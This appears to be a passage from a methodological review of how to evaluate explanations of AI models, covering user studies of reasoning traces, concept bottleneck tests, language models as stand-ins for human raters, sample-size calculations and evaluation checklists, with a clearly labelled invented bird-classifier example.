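Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and people may use this trace to check the answer. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people to find errors in traces written in six formats. All the original traces led to the right answer, and the researchers planted one mistake in some of them. A false alarm means someone reported an error in a correct trace.

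| Format | Errors located | False alarms | Preferred overall by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain steps | 95.5% | 7.7% | 22% |
| A series of smaller problems | 90.5% | 20.8% | 22% |
| The most common of several attempts | 73.2% | 12.5% | 0% |
| Direct answer | 60.0% | 12.5% | 6% |
| A plan, then its execution | 57.1% | 19.2% | 26% |
| A general template, then its application | 52.2% | 17.4% | 14% |

Plain steps worked best. People found far fewer errors when the format was a plan followed by its execution, but slightly more people preferred that format. The differences in false alarms are less certain because each person judged each format only once in this part of the study, so 7.7% and 20.8% probably correspond to about two and five people. People also saw all six versions of the same problem, so they could have found some mistakes by comparing them.

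*Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Schröppel, 2026) presents a format designed specifically for checking a model's reasoning. It divides the reasoning into self-contained steps, each with its goal and assumptions, and users can click to see which earlier steps a step depends on. They can also correct a single step and have the model redo the rest. In the test, 80 people checked four solutions to math word problems, and two of the solutions were wrong.

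People rated the new format significantly easier to use and more useful than an ordinary trace. But they judged 62% of the solutions correctly, compared with 68% for people with ordinary traces. When they recognised a wrong solution, their feedback led to a correct one 36% of the time, compared with 60%. Neither difference was significant, and the last comparison includes only people who recognised at least one mistake, who were 13 of the 37 with the new format and 24 of the 43 with ordinary traces. Schröppel suggests that the lower scores may be due to length, since the new traces are about three times as long.

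Neither study shows whether a trace makes people accept answers they should reject. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested this with problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants had finished high school but could seldom solve the problems themselves. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong.

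| What people saw with the problem | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | All judgements correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and one-sided arguments are "persuasive but not informative" because they raise acceptance whether or not the answer is right. The table only partly supports this. One-sided arguments raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, though more for the right ones. Full traces raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points but did not change acceptance of wrong answers.

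Arguments for and against were the only explanations designed to make people doubt the answer, and people who read them accepted the fewest wrong answers. This is promising, but the difference from the answer-only group is about seven judgements in a hundred, which could easily be chance. Total accuracy was the same as with full traces. Which of the two is better depends on how often the model is right and how harmful its mistakes are. If the model were right 80% of the time and people accepted answers at the same rates, they would be right about 69% of the time with traces and 65% with both arguments. Accepting every answer would make them right 80% of the time, so neither explanation would be worth reading for accuracy alone.

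People's opinions of the explanations were a poor guide to how useful they were. People rated one-sided arguments helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer in 83.0% of cases, and full traces in only 56.5%, even though the arguments came from a model that had no part in producing the answer. They accepted 86.7% of answers when they found the trace helpful and 35.6% when they found it unhelpful. But they were right more often when they found it unhelpful (66.7% of the time, compared with 55.8%), perhaps because they took an unconvincing trace as a sign that the answer might be wrong.

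### Why the results differ

An explanation can help people do better than the model only if they are sometimes right when the model is wrong. The averages for the sparrow study imply that people without help were right on roughly 70% of the images the model misjudged. Someone who always knew whether to follow the model or their own judgement would have been right on about 94% of all images. People with editable concepts were right 83% of the time overall and 60% of the time on the misjudged images. People who saw only the label were right on about 55% of the misjudged images. Seeing a wrong prediction seems to have led some people to give up a right answer, and the concepts did little to prevent this.

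People who already know the answer may gain nothing from an explanation. In the study by Palod and colleagues, participants who said they knew the solution judged 80.0% of answers correctly when they saw only the answer, compared with 63.6% with a full trace and 61.5% with arguments for and against. Accuracy among those who might have solved the problem given time was 47.4% with only the answer and 64.0% with both arguments. The figures for people who knew the solution probably rest on few judgements, because the researchers chose participants who were unlikely to know it.

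Bogani and colleagues similarly suggest that concepts help most when people are unsure. Without help, people were about equally accurate on the two tasks, at 76% for emails and 73% for sparrows, but they were much more confident about the emails, choosing the highest confidence rating for 25% of them, compared with 12% of the sparrows. People who are sure of their answer have little reason to study six concepts. However, the concepts were also clearer in one task than in the other, so it is impossible to tell how much of the difference in results was due to confidence.

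How easily people can check an explanation also matters. Anyone can look for a striped chest in a photograph, but people may reasonably disagree about whether an email has an "operational tone". When two of the researchers labelled the concepts, they agreed on 90% of the labels for the sparrows and 74% for the emails. The sparrow test was easier than ordinary use because Bogani and colleagues had selected photographs in which all six concepts were visible. Participants still left two thirds of the wrong concepts uncorrected.

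Checking a reasoning trace takes more work, since the reader may have to redo a calculation at every step. Plain steps keep this work small, and Schröppel's longer steps may have added more work in reading than they saved in checking. A good argument against the answer can reduce the work by pointing to a place where the answer might be wrong.

Even an easy check finds only the errors that show up in the explanation. If a model scores all six concepts of a sparrow correctly and still names the wrong species, someone who checks every concept will find nothing to correct.

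## In what order to run the tests, and how to read them

A developer should run the cheap tests first, because a failure there can make the expensive ones pointless. If readers can't tell what a concept name refers to, the developer has no reason to pay hundreds of people to make decisions with it. Passing an early test isn't enough to approve an explanation, since a model can have clear concept names and still give the concepts wrong scores.

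Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim hold that measures computed without people work best once user studies have shown that people can interpret that kind of model (cited in Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022, *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*). This is a reasonable objection to the order proposed here, and a good reason not to choose the best model by such measures. The objection matters less if the measures only decide whether a model goes on to the next test.

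| Step | Test | Control | What a failure rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People match terms to images | Images without the concept | Using the term in an explanation |
| 2 | Random words replace the names | Same number of concepts and same sparsity | Citing accuracy as evidence for the names |
| 3 | Masking the named part | Masking an unrelated part of equal size | Reading the score as evidence about this image |
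| 4 | Leakage measures and corrections | A version with yes-or-no concepts | Treating the named concepts as the whole reason |
| 5 | A language model predicts the outputs | No explanation; the class name alone | Little, until other readers fail too |
| 6 | People predict the outputs | Example images with predictions | Claiming that people can anticipate the model |
| 7 | People make decisions | The prediction alone; a placebo | Claiming that the explanations help |

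Other designs need different tests at steps 2 to 4. A selector model needs EVAL-X, which checks whether an independent network can predict the label from the selected words. For a prototype model, the developer can swap in patches from unrelated images. For a model that gives written reasons, the developer can swap in a text that only restates the answer.

### An invented bird classifier

The following classifier and its results are invented. It identifies 100 species using 40 named concepts and is right 80% of the time. A vision-language model labelled its training photographs. Like a concept embedding model, it passes each concept to the label predictor as a list of numbers.

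In step 1, people match 34 of the 40 terms to the right photographs. The other six include "migratory" and "elegant". The developer removes all six and retrains the model, which is still 80% accurate. Readers can now understand the vocabulary, but the developer doesn't yet know anything about the scores.

At step 2, a model built with 34 random words is 62% accurate, so the real names affected what the developer's model learned. If the model built with random words had been 79% accurate, the developer could not have cited accuracy as evidence for the names, but would still have gone on to step 3.

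At step 3, the developer uses photographs that clearly show each concept. For 28 concepts, masking the named part changes the score by 0.30 on average, and masking an unrelated part changes it by 0.04. For the other six, including "brown tail", both changes are about 0.05. Those scores are guesses based on the rest of the bird, so the developer drops these six concepts too. The retrained model is 79% accurate.

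The developer should also compare the scores with labels written by hand. With 50 photographs that show a concept, a detection rate of 80% has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. If 9% of birds have the concept, finding 50 examples at random takes about 550 photographs, so searching for them deliberately takes less work.

### When corrections work but the model leaks

At step 4, two tests give conflicting results. The leakage measure of Makonnen and colleagues shows that the concept representations contain 0.5 bits of information about the species beyond what the true concepts provide, compared with 0.03 bits for a version with yes-or-no concepts. But the leaky model responds very well to corrections. Its accuracy rises from 79% to 90% when the developer sets every concept to its true value.

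A model's accuracy after its concepts are corrected is suspiciously high if it exceeds that of the best possible predictor that sees only the true concepts. If that predictor would be 85% accurate, the model can exceed 85% only by using information that the corrections did not replace.

In *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (2025) added random noise to images and found that concept embedding models remained less accurate than on clean images, even after every concept had been corrected. The embeddings still carried information leaked from the noisy image. Ordinary concept bottleneck models, once corrected, were equally accurate on noisy and clean images. The researchers propose that a corrected model should always be at least as accurate as an ideal classifier that knows only the corrected concepts.

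The invented model fails this standard. On noisy photographs, corrections raise its accuracy from 52% to 68%, well below 85%. The developer can conclude that corrections help on photographs like those in the training data, but not that an expert can make the model reliable on unusual ones. However well the corrections work, the list of concepts is not the whole reason for a prediction.

The developer switches to the version with yes-or-no concepts. It is only 75% accurate, but corrections raise this to 85% with or without noise. (Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues offer a model that loses less accuracy by reducing the leaked part only when its concept predictions are uncertain.) Since the developer's model has changed, the developer repeats steps 2 and 3 before going on.

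### When a language model can stand in for people

Step 5 is cheap. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) ran 24,560 experimental settings with GPT-4o-mini for about $7. *ConSim* gave the language model a classifier's predictions on some texts, with or without explanations, then had it predict the classifier's outputs on new texts. The study withheld explanations of the new texts because they would have revealed the answers. Explanations made no clear difference when the model saw the real class names, but helped when the names were hidden. Two of the five methods for extracting concepts ranked below giving no explanation, so the no-explanation control is essential.

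With species names hidden, a language model predicts 40% of the invented classifier's outputs without explanations, 44% with explanations that only name the class, and 58% with the real explanations. The real explanations therefore contain information that at least one reader can use.

An explanation that helps a language model may not help people. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) found that language models could reproduce most conclusions of one user study. *Beyond Proxy Metrics* (Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley, 2026) tested 14 models on adaptations of five studies and compared each model's ranking of the explanations with people's. The average score was 0.65, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

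This is encouraging but weaker than it sounds. Three of the five studies compared only three conditions, and a random ranking of three items has a correlation of at least 0.5 with the correct one half the time. The study of decisions had no group that saw only the prediction. On a second version of that task, the models were so accurate without help that explanations could not improve their accuracy much.

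Kenny and colleagues also explain that a language model standing in for people can rank two explanations correctly even if its scores are wrong, as long as the errors are similar for both. Suppose people score 80% with an explanation and 76% with a placebo. A model that scores 83% and 78% gets the order right, but one that scores 83% and 85% reverses it. The ranking is therefore most likely to be wrong when the difference is small, and the models were most reliable when the explanations were of different kinds. A placebo is designed to look like a real explanation, so this comparison is best made with people.

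Kenny and colleagues suggest starting with about 100 test items. With that many, the model reproduced 93.4% of the pairwise orderings it gave on the full data. Adding more items makes the model's ranking more stable but doesn't bring it closer to people's rankings.

A stronger case for replacing people exists at step 1, where the task is to label images. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, give a rule for this:

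1. Have at least three people and the language model label the same 50 to 100 items.
2. Leave out one person at a time, and compare how well that person and the model each agree with the others.
3. Test whether the model does at least about as well, with an allowance for the higher cost of human labels.
4. Use the model if it passes this test against at least half of the people.

With three people, the model has to pass against two. *AltRA-Test* (2026) extends the idea to data in which different people labelled different items. It warns that such a test cannot detect errors the model shares with people. If everyone mistakes a yellow breast for a yellow belly, the model can pass by making the same mistake. The paper also recommends reporting how well people agree, because matching people means little if they hardly agree with each other.

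### How many people and photographs

At steps 6 and 7, a developer has to decide how many people to recruit. In *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, Peters and Carman (2023) reviewed 220 user studies. Of the 126 purely quantitative ones, 88.1% reported no power analysis, which calculates how large a sample has to be.

Suppose the developer wants to detect an increase in accuracy from 75% to 80%. By convention, the study should have a 5% risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist and an 80% chance of finding one that does. These choices give the constants 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual formula for two separate groups:

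n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

n = 7.84 · (0.1875 + 0.16) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090 judgements per group

If each person makes one judgement, that means 1,090 people per group. If each makes 20, it is tempting to divide by 20 and recruit 55. But some people are better at the task than others, so 20 judgements from one person contain less information than 20 from different people. With m judgements per person and a correlation of ρ between them, the required number of judgements grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For m = 20 and ρ = 0.05, this is 1.95:

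1,090 · 1.95 / 20 ≈ 107 people per group

A pilot study can estimate ρ. Asking each person for 40 judgements instead of 20 would reduce the required number of people only to 81.

Published studies are often designed to detect larger effects. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) assumed a "medium" effect and needed 53 people in each of six groups. If people's accuracy varied as much as in the calculation above, a medium effect would be a gap of seven or eight points between the best and worst of three groups.

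Ma, Lai and colleagues (2024) had about 30 people per group make 20 judgements each in *OpenHEXAI*, a software framework for such studies. On data about criminal defendants, participants were right 54.5% of the time when they saw only the model's predictions and 58.0% when they also saw explanations from LIME, a post-hoc method. Detecting a gap that small would take about 3,150 independent judgements per group, but each group made about 600, so the result doesn't show that the explanations were useless.

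The study must also include wrong predictions, because otherwise people who accept everything would score 100%. The acceptance rate for wrong predictions needs its own sample-size calculation. To detect a change from 50% to 55%, each group needs about 1,560 independent judgements of wrong predictions. That means 375 people per group if each person sees five wrong predictions, or 227 if each sees ten. The developer can include extra wrong predictions and weight the results afterwards, but people who notice many errors may become more suspicious than they would be in ordinary use.

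Readers need to know the denominator of a published error rate to interpret it. Ma and colleagues report "over-reliance" of 0.198 for people who judged loan applicants with SHAP explanations. Their figures show that this is a share of all decisions. Since the model was wrong on 32.5% of the data, people must have accepted roughly 60% of its wrong predictions.

### Accurate explanations that don't improve decisions

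At step 6, people correctly predict 57% of the invented classifier's outputs when given explanations and 50% when given example photographs. At step 7, volunteers for a wildlife survey accept or reject the classifier's identifications. There are three groups of 107 people, and each person judges 15 correct and five incorrect identifications.

| What volunteers see | Right ones accepted | Wrong ones accepted | Correct decisions |
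|---|---|---|---|
| Identification only | 88% | 52% | 78% |
| With a placebo | 90% | 54% | 79% |
| With the explanation | 92% | 56% | 80% |

The explanation's advantage over the placebo is one point, with a margin of error of about 3.5, so a benefit of five points is unlikely. This does not contradict the earlier tests, which did not measure whether people can tell right identifications from wrong ones.

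The developer can look for the reason by dividing the wrong identifications into two groups. In 40% of them, at least one concept score was visibly wrong, and volunteers who saw explanations accepted only 35% of these. In the other 60%, every score was correct, and the same volunteers accepted 70%. The placebo group accepted 54% in each group. The explanations helped people reject wrong identifications when a score was visibly wrong, but made them too confident in wrong identifications when every score was correct.

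The developer can claim that the explanations describe the classifier and can expose wrong concepts, but not that they improve the survey. A sensible next version would warn volunteers when the listed concepts fit several species. That version would need a new study, especially if the developer thought of dividing the errors only after seeing the results.

### Where checklists leave usefulness untested

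The best-known checklist is the Co-12, which Nauta and colleagues drew up from the research literature. Six of its properties concern an explanation's content (correctness, completeness, consistency, continuity, contrastivity and the complexity of its features), three its presentation (compactness, composition and confidence), and three the user (context, coherence and controllability). The checklist is a good way to find tests you have forgotten, such as checking whether retraining the model changes its explanations.

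A model can satisfy several of these properties without helping anyone. Nauta and Seifert treat the correctness of a prototype model's reasoning, its completeness and its contrastivity as largely guaranteed by design. A bird classifier that used images of car headlights to explain its predictions would meet all three. Nauta and Seifert place usefulness under "context" and recommend testing it with the intended users, but a developer can complete most of the list without such a study.

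A paper can also measure a property that depends on users without involving any users. Nauta and Seifert define coherence as agreement with users' knowledge and beliefs. *EXCODER* (2026), which applies the Co-12 to time series models, measures coherence by whether different explanation methods agree with each other. Two methods can highlight the same part of a signal even if that part means nothing to users.

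Nauta and colleagues found that only one in five papers introducing an explanation method tested it with users, and one in three gave only examples as evidence. For concept bottlenecks, Knab and colleagues report that the few user studies often test whether concept names are meaningful rather than whether people can use the explanations to make decisions or find faults.

Ma and colleagues provide a checklist for user studies that covers whether the researchers registered their plan in advance, whom they recruited and excluded, and whether they ran a pilot. A developer should add questions it omits: which control groups the researchers used, why the sample was large enough, and how many of the predictions were wrong. Without those answers, nobody can tell whether the explanations helped.
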